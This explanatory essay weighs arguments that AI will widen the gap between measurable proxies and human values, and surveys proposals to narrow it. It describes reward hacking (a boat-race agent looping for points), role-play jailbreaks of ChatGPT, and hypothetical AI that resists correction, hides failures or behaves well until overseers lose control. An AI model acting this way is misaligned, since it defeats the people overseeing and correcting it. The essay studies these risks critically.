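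Lawsuits can change a company's calculation by making the gap expensive. The $6 million awarded to Kaley is negligible for companies of this size, but Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites Bloomberg figures showing about 9,800 similar cases pending. The settlement with the states is much larger, but Meta will pay it over ten years. If it pays the full $18 billion, that is about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of the $86 billion Facebook took in during 2020. Florida's attorney general refused to join and called the payouts "peanuts". The settlement does not reveal the figures needed to tell whether the payouts outweigh what Meta earns from teenagers' attention.

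## The argument that more capable AI would widen the gap

OpenAI took about a day to restore an older model, and Facebook could have changed its ranking years before it did. In both cases people understood the system well enough to correct it. Many who make the amplification claim expect correction to become harder as AI becomes more capable. They can't test systems that don't exist yet, so they reason from present technology and institutions. One argument starts from the kinds of goals machine learning pursues best, another from how existing AI systems go wrong, and a third from the fact that institutions depend on human workers.

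### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a slow catastrophe. In his example, a campaign wants a voter called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the message most likely to win his vote.

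Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. The results arrive years later, and Bob never sees what another candidate would have done, so whoever helps him has to understand why their advice would lead to a good outcome.

Christiano lists five pairs of goals like this. The last column gives an invented case in which someone achieves the first goal but not the second.

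| Easier to measure | Harder to measure | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true | A chatbot wins an argument with a false statistic |
| Reducing a feeling of uncertainty | Increasing knowledge | A confident forecast calms an investor but is no better than a guess |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life | An app asks for ratings only after pleasant moments |
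| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime | Victims stop calling because nobody comes |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing control over resources | A shareholder grows richer but depends on advisers who mislead him |

His argument has four premises:

1. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure over short periods than goals they can't.
2. Machine learning increases this advantage, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well.
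3. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize measurable proxies.
4. People gradually lose the ability to notice when a proxy has failed and to correct it.

Christiano concludes that measurable goals, rather than human intentions, will eventually determine where society goes. He expects companies that once profited by serving customers to profit instead by manipulating them and capturing regulators, and police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people will respond with better proxies and new rules. But as the systems grow more complex, people will have to leave these fixes to AI as well, and that AI will also have measurable goals.

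The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 41 percent. Christiano himself wrote in the comments under his essay that his median expectation was that people would get AI to do what its operators intend well enough to avoid catastrophe.

It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Christiano expects people to keep getting richer for some time. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists possibilities that range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people lead worthwhile lives but have less influence over the long-term future than they could have had. The argument is mainly about who controls the future, so people could lose that control while their health and incomes improved.

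### Does machine learning favour what people can measure?

Evidence from institutions that long predate modern AI strongly supports the first premise. The English eye hospital found it easier to meet its target for new patients than to provide good care overall, and other patients lost their sight. The premise does not imply that measurable goals are bad, since English patients did wait less.

The gap in the second premise is the difference in how easily people can pursue the two kinds of goals, which is what Christiano means when he writes that machine learning will "widen the gap". Suppose AI makes a police force ten times better at reducing recorded crime and twice as good at preventing crime. The gap has widened, but residents are safer than before. They lose out only if the force improves its figures in ways that make them less safe, for example when both goals depend on the same limited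 resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies.

A critic on LessWrong asked in 2019 why anyone should single out measurability, when machine learning at the time also did better with huge datasets than with small ones and was poor at working out causes. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but economists have at most a few hundred yearly figures for it, so AI might improve the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. Any of these weaknesses could conceivably cause problems.

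The main reply was that the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved. Its proponent also expected AI to learn to do what people mean, but thought this ability was the least likely to develop. Later progress has partly supported the reply, because language models can now learn many tasks from a few examples.

Another reason to treat measurability as special is that it affects whether people notice a failure, as well as how often one happens. When a system has too little data, it usually predicts poorly, and its operator can see the low score. But a system with the wrong measure can earn an excellent score, so the operator has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

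Some of the experiments with language models support the second premise. Reinforcement learning made models exploit flawed tasks more often, and the increase was far larger in coding, where companies train heavily against automatic tests, than elsewhere. But companies can also use AI for the harder task in each of Christiano's pairs, because language models can represent some values that nobody has turned into a number. A more direct test would compare how fast successive models improve at the two tasks in one pair, such as persuading people and helping them judge correctly.

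### The missing evidence of 2019

The same critic saw no sign that Christiano's scenario had begun, although companies had already deployed a good deal of machine learning. If the failure is gradual, its early stages should be visible long before AI matches human abilities. The critic asked how capable the systems would have to become before anyone could expect to see the failure.

One reply was that AI still had very little effect on the economy. Another was that algorithms are biased, on the grounds that nobody can measure fairness and so nobody can train a system to be fair. A third was about social media. Clarke quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system trained to maximize clicks both finds posts its users like and changes the users, because people with extreme political views are easier to predict and so easier to supply with posts they will click on.

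Evidence published since then answers much of the objection. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking served users' stated preferences on political posts less well than chronological order did. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an adviser that left them less willing to repair a conflict. In both cases, a proxy diverged from a value in a system that uses machine learning, which is what the critic had asked for.

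Two of the 2019 replies have held up less well. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the unfairness of a hospital algorithm and reduced it by changing what the algorithm predicted, so at least some kinds of unfairness can be measured. The feed experiments show that engagement ranking promotes angry political posts, but they don't show Russell's mechanism, in which a system learns to make its users more extreme so that it can predict them better. Switching people away from Facebook's usual ranking in 2020 also didn't significantly change their hostility to the other party.

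There is less evidence of the trend the critic also asked about. The clearest example comes from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, which followed its grader more closely as training continued. The existence claim is much better supported than it was in 2019, while the amplification claim has gained only a few laboratory results.

### Reasoning from systems that are already misaligned

A philosophical argument from 2023 reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It concerns direct alignment, in particular whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers want it to. Its first step is to draw lessons from two failures, and its second is to consider which of them would carry over to much more capable systems.

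The first failure happened in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the game score, assuming this would make it try to win the race. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by approaching the finish line. The agent found a spot where it could circle, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and earned more points than it could have by racing.

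The other failure was ChatGPT in January 2023. OpenAI had used human ratings to train it to be accurate and inoffensive, but it still stated falsehoods with confidence, including, in one conversation, that 47 was larger than 64. Users who asked it to play a role could also get it to make racist remarks or explain how to build a petrol bomb.

Both systems might have failed because they lacked ability, as a weak chess program loses games it is trying to win. There are good grounds for rejecting this explanation in the boat race, because steering towards the finish is easier than finding the exact loop that earns the most points. A less capable agent might have missed the loop and raced properly.

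The argument has weaker support for language models. Earlier models solved more problems when users told them to think step by step, which suggests they already had the necessary knowledge. But writing out the steps may itself have made them more capable, just as a person may be able to multiply two large numbers on paper but not in their head.

From these cases the argument draws five features of misalignment:

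- It is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
- It is hard to remedy.
- It occurs under several different training methods.
- It tends to make a system less useful.
- It is the default result of machine learning, unless developers make a considerable effort to prevent it.

Some of these features are reasons to worry less about future AI. If misalignment makes a system less useful, companies have a reason to fix the system or not release it. A more capable model may also generalize better from human ratings and so make fewer mistakes that its raters would have marked down. Newer models rarely make mistakes when comparing numbers like 47 and 64.

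Other features of more capable AI could increase the risk. People will find it harder to judge an AI system's work when it is beyond their understanding, as a paper answering an unsolved scientific question might be. A more capable system can also find more ways to raise its score without doing the task. It might resist correction, because it can pursue almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down or changes that goal. A system that understood its own training could behave well until its developers were no longer able to stop it.

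The evidence for that last possibility is mixed. OpenAI's models reasoned more about grading during part of their training but seldom cheated successfully, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Neither finding shows a model waiting for a chance to pursue a long-term plan.

Whether misalignment is the default also depends on how strictly alignment is defined. If it means a perfect match with what designers want, almost every system is misaligned, including many that do no serious harm. On the argument's own terms, misalignment comes in degrees, so the argument needs evidence that the degree grows with capability. Two failures from very different kinds of systems cannot provide it. The conclusion is rightly conditional, saying that if very capable AI arrives in the next few decades, aligning it may be very difficult.

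### When institutions need people less

Both of those arguments are about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seized power. It says that institutions stay in line with human interests partly through deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought.

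A hypothetical port illustrates the second kind of influence. If a thousand dockworkers strike, no ships move, so the owners have a reason to pay them properly even when no law requires it. Once automatic cranes do the work, a strike costs the owners nothing. The workers can still vote and complain, but they have lost a source of influence that was never written into law. The cranes do exactly what their owners want, so this is a loss of social alignment without a failure of direct alignment.

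Governments similarly depend on workers to pay taxes, and on officials and soldiers to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI for revenue with a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil. Such a state has less financial reason to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people, and some were democracies before they found oil.

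Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. People with less economic power have less influence over politics, and a culture full of AI-generated material may change what they ask of politicians. AI systems may also act on harmful incentives more aggressively than people did. The process ends with people losing influence that they cannot regain.

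The three arguments therefore recommend different remedies.

| | Christiano's argument | Argument from present misalignment | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Systems optimize what is easy to measure | A system acquires a goal its designers did not want | Institutions no longer depend on people |
| Would direct alignment prevent it? | Largely | Yes | No |
| Who loses control | Society as a whole | The designers, and eventually everyone | Workers, voters and consumers |
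| Evidence that would support it | Measurable goals pull ahead as models improve | Stronger models are harder to correct | Institutions serve people less where they need them less |

"Largely" is a cautious entry because Christiano presents his scenario as the result of failing to make AI do what its operators intend. Clarke worries that it could happen even if people succeed. A company that really wants profit could ask an obedient AI system for profit and get the same manipulation of customers.

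### Criticism of gradual disempowerment

The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but was far from convinced. Its post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control. A single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. The post expects AI to be similar, because companies can copy models cheaply, many people will own them, and American and Chinese systems are unlikely to conspire against humanity.

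Even a large majority in a democracy today cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because laws protect its owner. Anyone who claims that people will lose control therefore has to say which decisions people can influence now and how strongly.

The point about collusion is less damaging. Each port owner has the same incentive to automate, so they can all stop needing dockworkers without conspiring. Marginal Revolution is right that competition among many owners can protect people from a single ruler. But competition also puts an owner who keeps workers on for the workers' sake at a disadvantage, so the checks and balances might protect owners from each other without helping anyone else.

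Wide ownership would be a stronger safeguard. If most people held shares in the companies that run AI, or if governments taxed those companies and distributed the money, people would keep an income without working. It is less certain that they would also keep their influence, because a shareholder who cannot understand what a company does has little control over it. Christiano makes the same distinction between wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

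Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose power include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. He thinks a smooth loss of power is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

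Jedlička also objects to the idea of a single worldwide process. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. He expects these places to take different paths. If he is right, researchers could check whether institutions serve people less in countries that automate faster.

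Jedlička's examples do not show that resistance succeeds, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of workers and companies who depend on AI for their livelihoods and would defend its expansion, which would speed up disempowerment. In 2019, Christiano had already expected popular movements for reform, but he thought that most would aim at the wrong targets and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička shows that the scenarios leave out a force that could change the outcome, but he doesn't estimate its strength.

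### How many decisions people hand over

Christiano's third premise matters for gradual disempowerment too, since institutions stop needing people only if they give the work to something else. Speed is one reason to expect them to give it to AI. If an AI system could simulate a full meeting in seconds, a company that waited a week for its managers to meet would struggle against one that did not wait. Managers might still ask their AI systems where these changes were leading, but that would help preserve human control only if the advice were good and the managers could act on it without losing out to competitors.

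Clarke explains why people may delegate even when they see the danger. He calls it a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each one loses by holding back alone. His example is American police departments that use software to predict crime although it is biased against people of colour. Hiring staff to deal with the bias costs money, and a chief who did so might report more crime and damage his career.

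Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this example in the comments, arguing that if the software reduces crime and costs, people might still choose it on reflection over a more expensive system with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that each such choice makes the software harder to remove later and sets a precedent for using more of it. So a decision to delegate can be sensible on its own and still contribute to a bad result.

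Clarke draws a parallel with the spread of farming. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers (researchers dispute part of the evidence), but farming supported more people, and larger communities displaced smaller ones. After some generations, farmers could not return to foraging because they had too many people to feed and had forgotten some of the skills. Clarke expects something similar if law and medical schools close because AI does the work of lawyers and doctors.

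The premise about delegation concerns the share of important decisions that take effect without anyone who could realistically stop them. The present share is hard to assess from the number of firms that use AI agents, because one firm may use agents every day and check everything they produce, while another uses them rarely but lets them act alone.

Existing cases show that organisations already delegate in ways that human review does not correct, so a person's formal role can be misleading. Doctors' reviews barely narrowed the gap left by the American hospital algorithm, officials kept Robodebt going after tribunals had ruled against it, and one AI agent in the attack on Hugging Face assigned tasks to hundreds of others. These cases come from a few functions and do not show how common such delegation is across the economy.

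Christiano's scenario also requires far more delegation than this. Clarke interprets it as assuming that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy, and a participant in the 2019 discussion guessed that the fraction was more than 90 percent. No economy is close to that. The third premise is a forecast about competitive pressure, and current use of AI can only show whether it is starting to come true.

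### Whether people could still notice and correct

The 2019 critic's first objection was historical and applies most directly to Christiano's fourth premise. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He later used it on a computer to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever was on the resulting plan.

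The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people try a new tool on everything, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there. Nobody forgot about love or justice just because computers could not calculate them.

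Defenders of the argument replied that there is no historical precedent for a world in which AI runs most of the economy. They also said that Dantzig's program only gave advice, so he could refuse to eat the diet it recommended, while many AI systems act directly in the world and make mistakes that are harder to spot than 500 gallons of vinegar in a diet.

Dantzig also chose the goal himself, would have had to eat the result, and could change the program. Neither reply mentions these advantages. In Robodebt, officials set the goal and controlled the formula, while benefit recipients suffered the results and could not change it. The error was as easy to understand as Dantzig's, yet the government kept using the formula for more than four years. The history of tools that people correct for their own use is therefore a poor guide to tools that one group applies to another.

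Robodebt only partly supports the fourth premise. People noticed the error early and knew how to fix it. Facebook's staff also understood the problem with their ranking and had a partial fix. These organisations lacked the will to correct their systems, whereas Christiano predicts that people will eventually lack the ability. For that to happen, more capable AI would have to hide failures or block repairs in a way that these systems did not.

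In Clarke's scenario, reported safety, health and satisfaction would look excellent because the systems optimize those figures, and critics would have only a vague sense that something was wrong. Later the systems might resist attempts to replace them, since these would lower their scores in the short term. A narrow police system might offer people better protection if they withdrew a complaint. A more general system might divide the opposition or cut funding for research into better goals.

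His closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with other tribes. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. But the British used the land to bring in more settlers, and once established they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control. By 1872 the Māori had lost much of their influence over the country's future.

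The parallel illustrates how individually reasonable choices can lead to a permanent loss of power. However, the British had their own interests, so the parallel fits an AI system with independent goals better than one that only maximizes a number. Clarke also chose cases in which people failed to reverse course, and he leaves finding cases in which they succeeded to future work. He calls his historical evidence far from decisive.

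Another of Clarke's examples points the other way. New York's police used a system called CompStat to track crime and decide promotions, and officers began to under-report offences. One year, recorded crime fell 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. These figures are rough because Clarke's source is a podcast. But people did find out about the under-reporting, because officers could describe what they and their colleagues were doing.

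Clarke thinks that such tampering could be harder to catch in machine learning systems because people cannot easily see how the systems work. Shah disagrees, arguing that researchers can examine an artificial network far more closely than a human brain. Another commenter replies that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why Facebook showed someone a particular post. Shah and the commenter are both right, since auditors can copy a model and test it thousands of times, which they cannot do with an editor, but the tests may not produce an explanation that an official or a voter can use.

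Failures might also come to light one at a time. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagines an AI system that lowers the reported crime rate by making the report form longer. People would soon notice, fix the problem and trust such systems less. The system would have to cause several more scandals before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and each scandal would slow its adoption. This argument is reasonable if systems learn mainly from public mistakes, but less reassuring if developers first train them in simulations, where a system could make its clumsy attempts out of public view.

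Perhaps the most important objection is that AI will also make people better at reasoning. People could use it to check reports, find flaws in proposals and explain complicated systems, so their judgement might not fall behind as the fourth premise assumes. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, said he expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's click-maximizing.

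Whether this works depends partly on the second premise. Helping someone find out what is true is one of Christiano's hard-to-measure goals, so he would expect it to improve more slowly than persuasion. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most participants found an adviser helpful even when it was steering them to a worse choice. An AI assistant trained only on users' approval might therefore make people more confident without improving their judgement.

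But checking a specific claim is often easier than judging a whole question. A person who can't decide whether a welfare system is fair may still be able to confirm that a formula assumes steady earnings, once an AI system has pointed it out. Developers could measure how many such errors an assistant finds, which would turn part of a hard goal into an easier one. Better reasoning of this kind would help most where people don't know about a failure, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem with Robodebt.

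The fourth premise is the weakest of Christiano's four. Long experience supports the first, some experiments support the second, and competition gives a clear reason to expect the third. The fourth relies mainly on historical parallels and on guesses about how AI would affect human judgement. Researchers could test it by planting known faults in increasingly capable systems and asking people to find and repair them with the best AI tools available. If people kept finding as many faults as before, and organisations kept repairing them as quickly even after automating most of the work, that would count strongly against the premise.

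## Proposals and trials for using AI to narrow the gap

Institutions often rely on crude numbers because nobody has time to read everything. A housing office that receives 50,000 repair requests a year may count how many its staff closed, although tenants care whether the repairs worked. A language model could read every request along with the tenant's later messages and estimate how many repairs worked. AI could make it practical to pursue goals that used to take too long to check, which is the opposite of what Christiano expects.

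Several research groups have proposed ways to use AI to narrow the gap, and some have tried them with people. So far the trials mostly measure whether people approve of the result or recognise their values in it, and they don't show whether anyone's life improved.

### Earlier repairs to recommender systems

Companies were adjusting their recommender systems to benefit users well before today's language models. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, give clickbait as an early case. Systems that recommended whatever people were likely to click on rewarded catchy headlines over good articles. Yahoo and Facebook therefore added "dwell time", the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, as a measure. Facebook and others later trained software on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made measures.

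Companies dealt with other problems in the same way, by naming a kind of content, training software to detect it, and changing the ranking to show more or less of it. Facebook used professional fact-checkers' ratings and users' reports of false news to find unreliable websites and near copies of debunked posts. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica matched a health app's suggestions to users' personalities, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts, and found that this could improve well-being. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" measure also began as a stand-in for well-being, but when Stray and colleagues wrote, the company had published nothing about the measure's effect on users.

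Stray and colleagues object that designers make such repairs one at a time, often after a problem is widespread, and fix the problems they happen to notice. A repair can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time spent in an app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They want users to have more say, for instance by reviewing a month of their own activity and rating how well it matched their goals.

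### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to preserve information about people's values through the chain from connection to revenue. They argue that both usual ways of recording values lose too much of that information.

One way to capture what people value is to record their preferences, as engagement ranking and training on human approval do. Such a record mixes values with impulse and social pressure, and it leaves out people's reasons. When two groups disagree about free speech, for example, their recorded preferences don't include the arguments that might bring them closer together.

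The other way is to write principles in ordinary language, as AI companies do when they tell a model to be helpful and harmless. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful to users" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The principle doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to guess each time. Principles written this way can also be political slogans or vague wishes, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from a public exercise in writing principles for an AI model.

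A thick model of value is a structured description that limits what can count as a value and records how values relate to each other. It might exclude goals, such as acquiring wealth, that are only a means to something else, or require a reason why one value improves on another. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

The comparison makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. Someone who values obeying scripture for its own sake may object to a format that treats the rule as a slogan and looks for something deeper behind it. It is also unclear how much the structure adds, since language models have become good at interpreting plain text. Training two copies of a model on the same people's values, one on prose and the other on a structured version, would help settle this.

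Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to personal AI assistants, agents that follow social norms, negotiation between AI systems, markets, and democratic regulation. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

### The moral graph

One of those few implementations is the moral graph. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who are also core authors of *Full-Stack Alignment*, tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

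A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how an AI model should answer. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what they pay attention to when they make such a choice, or asked for a story from their own life. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. People who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience. Of the participants, 97 percent arrived at a card.

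To find out which values people considered wiser, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about someone who moves from one value to another. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows from each value to the one judged wiser. Suppose participants judge "be sympathetic" wiser than two other values, and "help her think it through" wiser than "be sympathetic". A simple count of wins would rank "be sympathetic" first, by two to one. PageRank ranks "help her think it through" first, because it also receives the support that "be sympathetic" gained from the other two values.

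This might help reveal expertise. Among 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. People who had begun with ideological answers were at least as likely as others to say that their card expressed what they cared about, which partly addresses the worry about scripture.

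However, satisfaction is also a proxy. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people called an adviser helpful while it was steering them towards a worse choice. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more work. A simple check would be to show other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

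Participants also endorsed cards written for other scenarios about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 against 38.2 percent of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But their software had already picked cards similar to each participant's own, and the result could also mean that the cards are less specific to a situation than the theory requires.

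### The Habermas Machine

Better descriptions of individual values don't settle what a group should do when its members disagree. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating kidney transplants took into account how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After public consultations, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the reform as a success but presents the 20 years it took as a serious drawback.

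The Habermas Machine, a system built by Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, might speed up part of such a process. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

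Each participant privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings to simulate an election. The participants ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to draft a new set of statements.

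To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for every statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against experienced professionals.

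The criticisms made a difference. In three sets of groups, 64 to 68 percent of choices favoured the revised statement over the original. To test whether people simply preferred whatever they saw last, another experiment included some revised statements from a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms, and groups ranked those lower.

Group members' views also moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when they only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

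People want more than agreement from public debate, because a group can agree on something vague or mistaken. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. After processing the criticisms, the machine gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, which some would see as a fault and others as a useful protection.

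The participants also never spoke to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. If people value debate partly because it teaches them to deal with their opponents, they lose some of that value when they all sign a statement without meeting.

### Feeds ranked by stated values

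Other researchers have let people change a feed they already use. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension for X that collects about 70 posts from a user's "For You" feed and reorders them according to values the user has picked from a library.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested a similar tool based on the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If someone sets caring at 1, pleasure at −0.5 and the other values at 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for pleasure gets 4 points. A post that scores 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure gets −3 and goes towards the bottom.

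The researchers first tested whether people could see the difference. They showed 141 American X users two unlabelled feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants picked the correct feed 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed several did so 62 percent of the time. In the first experiment, people identified feeds ranked by caring in 90 percent of trials, but did no better than chance with "respect", which the tool defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others. Only 17 trials involved respect, so that result is uncertain, but it suggests that such tools may serve some values better than others, as crude numbers do.

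The order of posts in the reordered feeds was almost unrelated to X's ranking. The average correlation was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 53 percent of pairs of posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they reordered posts that X had already selected for each user, and any unrelated criterion would also give a correlation near zero.

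Each person used the tool in a single session, so the experiments show that people can steer a feed, but not that they would keep using the tool or feel better for it. Ziv Epstein, who worked on both the extension and the study of X's values, says in Stanford University's account that the tool is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can shut out values they dislike.

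The Bluesky experiment and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* provide better evidence that showing people fewer toxic or hostile posts can help. Researchers chose what to reduce in both studies, so neither result shows what happens when users set the values. Ranking by stated preference can also go wrong, as it did when Milli's simulated feed mainly removed posts from the other political side.

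### When the new measure becomes a target

A description in words has to be turned into a score before a computer can optimize it. To train a model on the moral graph, people or another language model would rate how well each reply fits a values card. The Habermas Machine uses predicted approval, and the feed tool uses GPT-4o's ratings. These scores are all proxies, and optimizing hard for them could exploit their errors.

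GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. This is good accuracy, but the people who wrote those posts had no reason to seek high ratings from GPT-4o. If a large platform promoted posts that score highly for caring, advertisers would learn to add phrases like "we love this community" to their offers.

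Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the moral graph should cause less trouble because each value applies only in a particular context. The context changes many times in a conversation, so a model is less likely to push one value to an extreme everywhere. They also think their values cards are much closer to what people care about than goals or preferences are.

The argument from context is reasonable, though Klingefjord and colleagues concede that over-optimization could still happen within a context. The argument that the proxy is closer to the real value is weaker, because a strong search can still find the rare errors in a nearly perfect proxy. They tested neither argument, because their study ended before anyone had trained a model on the graph. At the time, they were training one on a larger graph.

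The Habermas Machine comes closest to a test. Its reward model selected statements, and people then ranked the results, including on topics absent from its training. The predictions were therefore good enough for a modest search, for example among 32 drafts. A harder test would search many thousands of drafts and check whether people's actual approval kept rising with the predicted approval.

Short interviews may offer a better defence than either of these arguments because they would let people keep updating the proxy, one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies. Participants in the moral graph exercise took a median of 15 minutes, so an organisation could repeat it every few months. Frequent updates would help only if people noticed a failure and the updates reached whoever controls the system.

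### Who would adopt a better measure?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often decide what to launch based on engagement, as Facebook did with its partial remedy for divisive posts. This practice would also be an obstacle to adopting a better measure of connection.

How big the obstacle is depends on how much engagement a company would lose, and the evidence is mixed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an experiment in which lowering the rank of posts with anti-democratic attitudes led to no measurable loss of engagement. But when Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile political posts, people spent less time on X.

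A browser extension avoids the problem because it doesn't need the company's consent. It helps only the people who install it, and it can rearrange only the posts the platform has already selected for them. It doesn't change what everyone else sees or the incentives of the people who write the posts.

To change suppliers' incentives, Edelman and colleagues propose an AI-enabled "intermediary" for markets that would negotiate for a large group of customers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers benefit, judged by the customers' own values. They argue that AI could assess benefits that used to be too expensive to measure, and that a large group could bargain with a big company on more equal terms.

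In an invented example of how this might work, ten thousand people each pay $20 a month for an AI assistant, so the company earns $200,000 a month whether or not the assistant helps them. They join an intermediary, which asks what they want from the assistant, and many say they want to finish a course or see more of their friends. The intermediary agrees to pay the company $10 a month for each user, plus up to $10 more depending on how much progress the user makes. If the assistant helps users achieve 30 percent of what they hoped for, the company earns $130,000 a month. If a redesign raises that to 70 percent, it earns $170,000. The company therefore has a reason to spend up to $40,000 a month on making the assistant more useful, even if people then use it less.

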